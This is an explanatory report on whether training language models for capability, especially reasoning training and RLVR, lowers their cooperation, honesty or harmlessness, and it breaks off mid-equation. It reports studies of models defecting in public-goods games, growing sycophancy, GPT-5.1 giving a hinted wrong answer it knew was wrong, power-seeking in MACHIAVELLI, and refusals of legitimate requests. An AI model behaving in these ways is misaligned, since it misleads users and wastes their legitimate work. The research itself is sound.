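# Does training AI models for capability make them less cooperative, honest or harmless?

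## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their developers want them to solve hard problems and to behave well toward the people and programs they deal with. This report covers whether training a model to be more capable makes it less cooperative, honest or harmless. Most writing on how these two aims relate is about the reverse question of how much ability a developer gives up by making a model safe.

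An experiment in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) shows why the question arises. Each model acted as one of four players, who could each put money into a shared pot or keep it. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, which OpenAI built to reason at length before answering, contributed in only 20.

"Prosociality" is a general term for conduct that benefits others or spares them harm. Cooperation means taking the option that helps the group or the other player. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. It described a harmless model as one that avoids offensive or discriminatory output and declines to assist with dangerous acts. It counted accuracy as part of honesty, but it helps to separate the two. A model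 is honest if it says what it believes, and accurate if what it believes is true.

### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. More pretraining generally makes a model more capable, but it does not make the model an assistant, because predicting a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

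Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into an instruction-following one, InstructGPT, in three steps. First, 40 contractors helped write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 more prompts and was trained to earn higher scores from the reward model. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

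Safety training can use the same methods with different data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and compared pairs of its responses. Their choices determined the reward used in training. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. So harmlessness, at least in these models, came from a particular stage of training.

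Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and a model trained this way is a reasoning model. There are two main methods. In imitation, the developer collects worked solutions, called reasoning traces, and trains the model to reproduce them. The other method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for RLHF with a checking program in place of the reward model. For mathematics the program compares the answer with the known solution, and for code it runs a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise:

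$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is what the model writes, and $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term penalizes drifting from a reference version of the model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The reward typically depends on the final answer alone, as *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes, although a checker can also score intermediate steps.

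The two methods could affect conduct quite differently. Imitation passes on whatever the traces contain, including any caution or carelessness. A right-or-wrong reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a considerate solution and a callous one receive the same reward if both reach the right number. Developers often combine the methods, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the usual order as demonstrations first, then reinforcement against the checker. In Tulu 3, RLVR came last, after training on human preferences.

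Thinking mode is a setting that turns the written chain of thought on or off, or changes its length, when someone uses the model. It differs from both methods because it doesn't change the model's weights. In the shared-pot game, Li and Shirado recorded 99 contributions in 100 trials from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and 93 with it on. This gap is much smaller than the one between GPT-4o and o1, which are separately trained models.

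### The alignment tax

The usual name for a conflict between capability and good conduct is the "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for what is lost by insisting on alignment if an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants would be less competent than one that does not. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, had described the loss as one of time, because an aligned system needs extra code and testing, and its builders cannot always take the fastest route.

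Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax by giving models of different sizes a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On Python programming problems, the prompt lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered accuracy at every size.

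Ouyang and colleagues found larger losses from actual training. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
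| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing the original next-word objective back into the training recovered most of the performance lost to RLHF, and the resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt, and the SQuAD score stayed about four points down. Some kinds of alignment training reduce performance by almost nothing. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), a model learned to abstain from questions it could not answer, and GPT-4's rating of its helpfulness on other requests went from 8.62 to 8.61 out of ten.

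Jan Leike, one of the leads of the InstructGPT project, later divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is ability lost relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, Leike guessed that this was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment causes, which was about nine months for the first InstructGPT model. Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in computation instead of benchmark points. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it needs twice the computation, so the tax is 100 per cent.

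Counted this way, the alignment tax can be negative. Pretrained models are hard to use because they aren't trained to help anyone, and Ouyang's labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. But the argument depends on counting helpfulness as part of alignment. Restrictions on content can still make a model less useful, for example when it refuses a legitimate request, and Leike thought the preference figures didn't include that loss.

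Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a formal definition. It treats a model's internal state at one layer as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in that space. Let $v^*$ be the safety direction, of length one, and let $P_C$ be the projection onto the subspace that the capability directions span. The tax rate is then

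$$\tau = \lVert P_C v^* \rVert^2,$$

which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, safety lies at right angles to every capability, and a developer can increase it for free. For a single capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ that is compatible with a capability change $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2},$$

where $B$ limits how far training may move the internal state. Take $B = 1$ and an angle of 60 degrees. Holding capability fixed allows a safety gain of 0.87. Letting capability rise by 0.5 allows a gain of 1, the most the budget permits. This is Young's version of the negative tax, in which a capability gain subsidises safety because the two directions partly agree.

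Young interprets $\tau = 1$ as the case where any safety gain requires a capability loss, but squaring the projection removes its sign. If the safety and capability directions coincide, the equation gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, and both rise together. A gain in one requires a loss in the other only if the directions are opposite. So $\tau$ seems better understood as a measure of how strongly safety and capability are linked than of how much one must fall for the other to rise.

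Young also splits $\tau$ into a part set by the structure of the data and a part that comes from packing many features into limited dimensions. The second part shrinks as models get wider, unless the number of capabilities grows in proportion. All of this depends on the straight-line assumption. Earlier experiments fit the theory, but Young does not count them as evidence for it, because any theory that allows a continuous range from full trade-off to independence would fit them too.

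### Turning the question round

The alignment tax is capability lost to safety. The quantity of interest here is the change in good conduct that capability training brings about:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{model with added capability training}) - P(\text{same model without it})$$

$P$ is some prosocial measure, such as the share of trials in which a model cooperates. Everything else stays fixed, including the starting weights, the safety training, the test and the scoring. The ideal experiment would copy a model, train only the copy with RLVR, and give both models the same test. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 does not meet that standard, since OpenAI may have changed other things between them. A developer might also repair the damage with more safety training, perhaps losing some capability. The released model would then show a smaller change than the capability training caused.

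$\Delta P$ can be negative, a fall in prosociality, or positive, a rise. The remaining possibility is decoupling, in which capability goes up and the prosocial measure moves independently of it. Decoupling does not require that conduct stay still. Cooperation might fall in one model and rise in the next, for reasons that have nothing to do with how capable either is. Young's geometry has room for all of these. If capability training pushes the internal state a distance $B$ straight along the capability direction, safety changes by $B\cos\alpha$, which is positive, negative or zero depending on the angle. (Real training is unlikely to follow so clean a line.)

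One reason to expect capability training to make models less cooperative, honest or harmless is that training on a narrow reward may overwrite earlier habits. InstructGPT lost almost 18 points on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, as a side effect of running RLHF without the pretraining text. Capability training could unintentionally weaken refusals or candour in the same way, particularly where it comes after the safety training. The drift penalty in RLVR ought to limit this, but when Ouyang and colleagues raised their penalty to 100 times its default value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they still did not recover the lost scores. The comparison with InstructGPT is only an analogy, since its reward and its losses were both of a different kind.

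Reasoning may also help a model notice that it would gain by acting selfishly. In the shared-pot game, the experimenters double whatever the four players put in and divide it equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets back only fifty cents of it, so each player does better by keeping the dollar, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with two dollars instead of one. A model that works through the payoffs step by step is more likely to find the argument for keeping the money. Li and Shirado started from an earlier experiment in which people who decided faster cooperated more, although researchers still dispute what that result means. Reasoning could have this effect even if the habits a model learned in earlier training are intact, because the model now thinks before it acts.

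The argument that greater capability makes models more cooperative, honest or harmless is that better understanding makes norms easier to follow. Li and Shirado also raised the possibility that a model that reasons further might notice that everyone loses when everyone keeps their money. Askell and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better on tests of harmlessness when given their prompt, even though none of its fourteen conversations showed an assistant resisting a harmful request. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* says there is some truth in the broader view that safety will improve with scale as other capabilities do, but objects that the technical work and human institutions may not keep pace.

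However, a model can understand one norm and follow another. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.196 on an automatic measure of toxicity when the prompt asked for respectful text, against 0.233 for GPT-3. It scored 0.400 when the prompt asked for the opposite, against 0.285 for GPT-3.

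## What different comparisons between models can show

Few studies run the ideal experiment of training only one of two identical models. Most compare existing models, so what they can show depends on what else differs between those models. Five designs are common, and they vary widely in how much they hold fixed.

### Five designs

The loosest design is to score many released models for capability and conduct, then look for a correlation. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) made a similar comparison of 19 open models, using regression to test how well training, architecture and size predicted success at a task. The type of training alone accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation. But models with different types of training also differed in how much they could write before answering, from a single word fragment for base models to a long chain of thought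 for reasoning models. The 86 per cent therefore includes the effects of both training and thinking before answering. Models compared this way can also differ in developer, pretraining text and release date.

Comparing successive releases from one developer removes the differences between companies, but outsiders usually don't know what the company changed from one release to the next. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on emotional support, rating each trait from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average over nine traits fell by only 0.32. GPT-5 recovered 3.46 points when the prompt told it to listen instead of advising, so it had not lost the ability. Huang and colleagues could only hypothesize that the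 score fell because training for helpfulness had gone too far.

Sibling models come from the same developer, which trained only one of them for reasoning. They often share a pretrained base, so that their pretraining doesn't differ. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) describes two such pairs, from the Olmo and Qwen families, as "controlled comparisons". That description seems too strong, because siblings can still differ in all their post-training. The study also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for the ordinary models but left it at the default for the reasoning models.

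A same-weights comparison tests one model with thinking on and then off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) could make this comparison with three Claude models and Qwen3 32B, but not with Olmo 3.1, because its Think and Instruct versions are separate sets of weights.

The last design compares checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. If the developer saved one just before a known training step and another just after it, that step is the main difference between them.

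### The parts of a difference between siblings

The gap between a reasoning model and its ordinary sibling is a sum of four effects:

$$P_{\text{reasoning}} - P_{\text{ordinary}} = R + O + T + M$$

$P$ is again the measure of conduct. $R$ is the effect of reasoning training, and $O$ is the effect of all other differences in post-training. $T$ is the effect of thinking at the time of use, and $M$ is the effect of differences in measurement. (If the siblings do not share a base, the sum needs a fifth term for pretraining.)

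One way to make the sum exact is to imagine turning the ordinary sibling into the reasoning one in four steps, with each term equal to the change in $P$ at its step. The steps, in order, are adding the reasoning sibling's reasoning training, swapping in the rest of its post-training, letting the model think, and switching to the test conditions that researchers used for the reasoning sibling. The order matters if the effects interact. For example, thinking might have little effect in a model without reasoning training and a large effect in a model with it, in which case $T$ has no single value.

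$M$ is easy to overlook and can be large. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested published RLVR models under one standard set-up. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against a reported 46.7 per cent. On tests this small, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points in either direction. These are capability scores, but cooperation and refusal rates also depend on sampling settings, the length limit and the scoring method. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test.

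Answer formats cause a similar problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models that were also trained on examples without reasoning failed to produce the requested answer line on 33 to 40 per cent of questions, which accounted for part of their apparent loss of reasoning. Similarly, a test that counts unreadable answers as refusals to contribute could understate how cooperative a model is.

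| Design | What varies | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Many released models | Nearly everything | $R$, $O$, $T$, $M$, and the effects of developer, size and pretraining |
| Successive releases | Whatever the developer changed | $R$, $O$, $T$, $M$, and often the effects of size and pretraining |
| Siblings with a shared base | Post-training, thinking and perhaps test conditions | $R$, $O$, $T$, $M$ |
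| Same weights | Thinking | $T$ |
| Checkpoints | One training step | $R$, if the step is reasoning training and nothing else |

The last two rows assume that researchers test both versions under the same conditions, which removes $M$. The checkpoint row also assumes that both checkpoints think or neither does. If only the later one thinks, the difference is $R + T$.

### An invented example

Suppose an ordinary model cooperates in 90 of 100 trials and its reasoning sibling in 30, a fall of 60 points. All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher then turns off thinking in the reasoning sibling, changes nothing else, and counts 35 cooperative trials. The effect of thinking, $T$, is therefore −5 points, so the other three terms must add up to −55.

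It is tempting to blame reasoning training for the 55 points, because thinking can't explain them. But with thinking off, the weights still carry the results of everything the developer did in training. Each of these histories fits the scores equally well:

| Possible history | $R$ | $O$ | $M$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training made the model much less cooperative | −50 | −5 | 0 | −55 |
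| The ordinary sibling had extra training in being agreeable | 0 | −50 | −5 | −55 |
| Reasoning training made the model more cooperative, but other differences outweighed it | +10 | −60 | −5 | −55 |

Separating the effect of reasoning training from other causes requires also testing the reasoning sibling as it was just before that training. If that checkpoint cooperates in 38 trials with thinking off and the same test conditions, reasoning training lowered cooperation by 3 points, and the remaining 52 points of the difference came from something else.

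Huang and colleagues ran into this problem. Three reasoning models scored 2.21, 1.92 and 2.74 points below ordinary models from the same developers on advice restraint, which at first suggested that reasoning reduced restraint. But the pairs were loosely matched, such as OpenAI's o3 and the later GPT-5.4. When Huang and colleagues switched thinking on and off in 11 models, thinking raised the score by an average of 0.17, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to 0.57. They rightly withdrew the claim that reasoning reduces restraint. However, they also concluded that "reasoning-mode tuning" has no effect, which a thinking switch cannot test because the model has had the same training in both settings.

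*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared Claude with thinking on and off, but acknowledged that Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model, which outsiders can't test.

Turning thinking mode off may not stop all of a model's reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 problems. With thinking on, the model wrote 11,394 tokens on average and got 63 per cent right. With thinking off, it got 24 per cent right but still wrote 4,062 tokens, far more than it needed to state an answer. If some reasoning continues in the "off" setting, the comparison probably understates $T$, and part of the 55 points in the invented example could be an effect of thinking.

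Reinforcement learning can make this worse. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models trained entirely with thinking off and attributes much of their improvement to reasoning habits that spread from thinking mode. It also describes earlier work in which a model's answers with thinking off became nearly as long as those with thinking on. So a researcher who compares checkpoints with thinking off should also check how much each one writes. Otherwise the estimate of $R$ may include some of $T$.

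### What published checkpoints make possible

Outside researchers can use the checkpoint design only where developers publish checkpoints, which a few developers now do. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 through each stage of post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used 66 checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families to study the effects of pretraining.

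The most useful family for this question is probably Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. In Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), *Olmo 3*, the developers describe three lines of models that go back to one base: Think, which reasons at length, Instruct, which answers directly, and RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RLVR. Think and Instruct each went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation of example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. These are their scores on the developers' safety tests, where higher is safer:

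| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 7 billion parameters | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Instruct, 7 billion | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Think, 32 billion | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8, then 83.6 after a longer run |
| Instruct, 32 billion | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter Think model's safety score by 3 points. In the larger Think model, extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data added 14.8 points. Comparing the finished 7-billion-parameter models would instead suggest that reasoning training makes a model less safe, because the Think model scores 16.9 points below the Instruct model.

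The siblings also share a stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think model as it was after SFT, because this improved Instruct's performance. Both siblings therefore learned from reasoning traces, so that shared stage can't by itself explain the gap between them. The gap had already appeared by the end of Instruct's own SFT, which used different data and taught the model to answer without a visible chain of thought.

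Even so, RLVR may not account for all of the 3-point rise. The reinforcement stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and it combined checkable rewards with scores from a language model acting as judge, which may have contributed. RL-Zero comes closer to pure RLVR, but it had no safety training beforehand, so it can't show whether RLVR weakens such training.

The same problem arises whenever a training stage has several components. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models for their tendency to give the same one-word answers. It also compared some of them stage by stage, and called those comparisons correlational. They can show at which stage a habit appeared, but not which part of the training data caused it. To identify the cause, the study proposed training an open model with and without the suspect examples.

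Open recipes make that kind of experiment possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarted OLMo 2 1B from a published checkpoint late in its training and replaced some of the training text. It then gave the altered model and a control identical post-training, including two rounds of RLVR. The aim was to detect whether a model had seen particular texts, but the same method could test whether reasoning data changes how a model behaves.

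The choice of starting checkpoint matters too. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and compared them with instruction-tuned models because a comparison with pretrained models would have mixed learning to reason with learning to follow instructions. That is a sound choice, but it isolates the effect of imitation only if each reasoning model was trained from the instruction-tuned model it is compared with. If the two were trained separately from the same pretrained model, the difference between them also reflects instruction tuning ($O$).

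Without checkpoints, researchers can often only list possible causes for a difference between models. *Medmarks* (2026) found that the reasoning versions of the Ministral models did worse than the ordinary versions on almost all its medical datasets. Its possible explanations included forgetting, differences in post-training data, too little reasoning training and a fault in the rewards, but the results could not distinguish between them.

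### How pooling developers can reverse a trend

A correlation across many models can point the wrong way even if every score is accurate. Here are six invented models from two developers:

| Developer | Model | Capability score | Cooperation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 20 | 70 |
| A | A2 | 30 | 75 |
| A | A3 | 40 | 80 |
| B | B1 | 60 | 30 |
| B | B2 | 70 | 35 |
| B | B3 | 80 | 40 |

Among each developer's models, cooperation rises by 5 points for every 10 points of capability. A single straight line fitted to all six models falls by about 8 points for every 10. Developer B's models are more capable and, perhaps because of how it post-trains them, less cooperative. This difference between companies produces the downward slope, which could be mistaken for an effect of capability. With other numbers, pooling the models could just as easily hide a real fall in cooperation.

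Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, a name Colin Blyth gave it in 1972 after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson (*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, 2021). It has appeared in studies of language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of similarity between languages predicted how well a skill learned in one would carry over to another. The correlation was −0.18 when 396 results from three models were pooled, but 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51 within the individual models. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) reported the same kind of reversal among models that differed in depth, learning rate and amount of training data. The reversal appeared when the set included models trained with unusually high learning rates.

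The remedy is to compare models within each developer or family first, and then average the differences. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for cooperation in seven families of open models. It tested three checkpoints from each family: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model after a further stage of preference training or reinforcement learning. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games with one another for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. Seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the pretrained models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after the further stage.

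### Few models, extreme scores and confounded sizes

Liu and colleagues compared seven model families, which is a lot for this kind of work but still a small sample. On average, a longer history reduced cooperation by 2.8 points more after the last training stage than after SFT. The standard deviation across families was 4.4 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −6.9 to 1.2 (negative values mean a larger fall), so the true average difference could be zero. In the shared-pot game with forty visible rounds, the last stage lowered cooperation by less than 1 point on average, but the standard deviation was 20, so it must have raised cooperation considerably in some families and lowered it in others. The training methods in that last stage also differed between families, so there may be no single effect to estimate.

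More trials would not help much here, because a comparison of two sibling models is a sample of one pair, however many games each one plays. A thousand games with one model give a precise score for that model, but almost no evidence about whether the next model would behave the same way.

Reliably estimating a correlation across released models takes far more models than most studies have. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users compare chatbots, could match only 10 to 38 model versions with scores on capability benchmarks. With ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.19 to 0.86. The models in such a sample may also be variants of one another, and so not independent. The study also warns that the same public model name can cover versions with different system prompts and computing budgets.

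Even a controlled training experiment can mislead if it trains each version only once, because the same recipe produces different models with different random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found a gap of 6.3 percentage points between two single runs, which was no larger than differences between seeds could produce. A comparison over 15 runs gave better evidence. It found a similar gap of 6.9 points in favor of leaving out the non-reasoning examples, which was too large to be chance.

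Scores near the top or bottom of a scale cause a different problem, since they can move far in only one direction. In Li and Shirado's shared-pot game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already contributed nearly every time with thinking off, so turning thinking on could lower its score a lot but barely raise it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) chose its starting model to avoid this problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was too weak, because its failures would mostly have shown that it couldn't do the task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8 per cent after only 20 steps of training, which left little to observe. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which fell between the two.

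Weak models bring a further complication in tests of cooperation, because a model that doesn't understand a game can look generous. One of Liu and colleagues' games lets each player pay to give a larger benefit to the others. The pretrained models gave about 54 per cent of the time, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. After SFT, the rate was between 13 and 16 per cent. Choosing at random between two options would give 50 per cent. The fall might therefore be partly a change from confusion to understanding, and not only from kindness to selfishness. (Some of the pretrained models did react to the history of play, so they were not all answering blindly.)

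Finally, size and generation tend to change together. If a developer's newer models are also its larger ones, a correlation between size and cooperation may reflect newer training data and methods. Researchers can separate the two by comparing models of similar size from different generations, and models of different sizes within one generation. Huang and colleagues did this with 15 Qwen models. The quality of emotional support correlated more strongly with generation (rank correlation 0.80) than with size (0.57), and among models of about 27 to 32 billion parameters, the score rose by 3.07 points across generations. But a new generation can bring changes to pretraining data, safety training and reasoning training all at once, so even with size held fixed, the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

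## What tests of prosociality measure

All five designs depend on $P$, the measure of conduct, but a test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Some tests measure whether a model can recognise the right thing to do, while others measure what it does when doing the right thing puts it at a disadvantage. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) points out that a model can call honesty important and still lie to avoid admitting a mistake. Capability training could raise that model's score on a test of moral knowledge without making it more honest.

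### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow a model's capability. The title means passing off gains in capability as gains in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. These scores form a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights form a vector, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, and the capability score of model $i$ is

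$$c_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i.$$

This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in the benchmark scores. It was −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

The last step is to give the same models a safety test, scored so that higher is safer, and correlate the results with $c$. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If no two models tie, it is

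$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s rank for capability and its rank for safety. A value of 1, or 100 per cent, means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Because ranks ignore distances, a strong correlation can go with very small differences in behaviour.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
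|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday scenarios | +82.2% | +81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores correlate with capability about as strongly as scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate with each other (81.5 per cent). Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while the other two prosociality tests measure propensities. But they warned against relying on that distinction without checking how each new test correlates with capability.

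They also described the two negative correlations as low, because they counted anything below 40 per cent as low. That makes sense for detecting safetywashing, since nobody can pass off a capability gain as a safety gain if the safety score falls. But for the question of how capability affects conduct, −66.8 per cent is a strong result. It means that the more capable of these chat models tended to be more sycophantic, and the correlation is about as strong as the average positive correlation between two capability benchmarks (67.5 per cent).

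The sycophancy correlation was almost the same in base models (−65.6 per cent), so post-training probably does not fully explain it. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so the models may have behaved similarly despite the correlation. The chat models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are not reasoning models. These correlations are therefore better evidence about size and pretraining than about RLVR.

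### Newer results on sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI

Studies since then disagree about whether sycophancy grows with capability. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small open models score images of fantasy characters, and found that larger models were much less sycophantic ($r = -0.96$, although the reported p-value implies a sample of only about six). *Perturbation Probing* (2026) also found that resistance to sycophancy rose with size in the Qwen family. But at 4 billion parameters, the newer Qwen3.5 was less resistant than Qwen3, scoring 6.42 compared with 13.09 on the paper's measure.

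*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a contrary result. On 100 hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint in the prompt, GPT-5.1 gave in to the hint 8 times and GPT-3.5 never did. The proposed explanation is that a model needs some ability to build a plausible route from its own working to the wrong number before it will give in. GPT-3.5 did give in on easier problems, 24 to 32 per cent of the time.

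*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) appears to report the same experiment and examines what GPT-5.1 wrote in the eight cases. The model typically worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted number anyway. That doesn't look like rationalisation, so the explanation is doubtful.

Sycophancy shows no steady trend across Google's Gemini models. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. The kind of pressure can also matter more than the model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images under five kinds of pressure. GPT-5.4-Mini was clearly more sycophantic than Grok-4.2-Reasoning under "statement" pressure (78.9 per cent of answers against 52.7) but perhaps less sycophantic under "conviction" pressure (17.9 per cent against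 24.7). Because results vary this much, the correlation of −66.8 per cent is best read as applying to one test and the models of its time.

MACHIAVELLI has a different weakness, which is that it can mislabel actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark's power score adds up physical energy, money, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found a choice where the benchmark labels taking an afternoon nap as more power-seeking than impersonating a rich guest to get past a list.

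For newer models, MACHIAVELLI scores often appear only as part of an average. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a Risk Index that averages MACHIAVELLI with five other tests, including one for overconfidence and one for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in capability but ninth in safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked close behind it in capability and first in safety. The most capable models were therefore not consistently the safest or the least safe. It isn't possible to tell from the index whether MACHIAVELLI's own correlation with capability has changed.

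There is better evidence that post-training can change MACHIAVELLI scores. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained two models at OpenAI with the same amount of computation. One had only standard reinforcement learning data. The other, for which 5 per cent of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, did better on MACHIAVELLI. A developer's choice of training data could therefore create or remove a correlation between MACHIAVELLI scores and capability across releases.

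### Agreement with human moral verdicts

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a fatal crash, and collected 40 million decisions. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put such dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, species, social status and the number of people at risk. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much a change in it shifted the model's choices. The nine estimates form a vector $a$, and the measure of disagreement is the distance from the corresponding human vector:

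$$D = \lVert a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{human}} \rVert.$$

Larger models came closer to people. $D$ fell in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer. Size alone explained about half the variation. A further regression allowed for differences between model families, extended reasoning and release date. Leaving out the date, its main terms are

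$$\log_{10} D = \text{constant} - 0.12\,\log_{10} S - 0.16\,E + 0.057\,E\,\log_{10} S,$$

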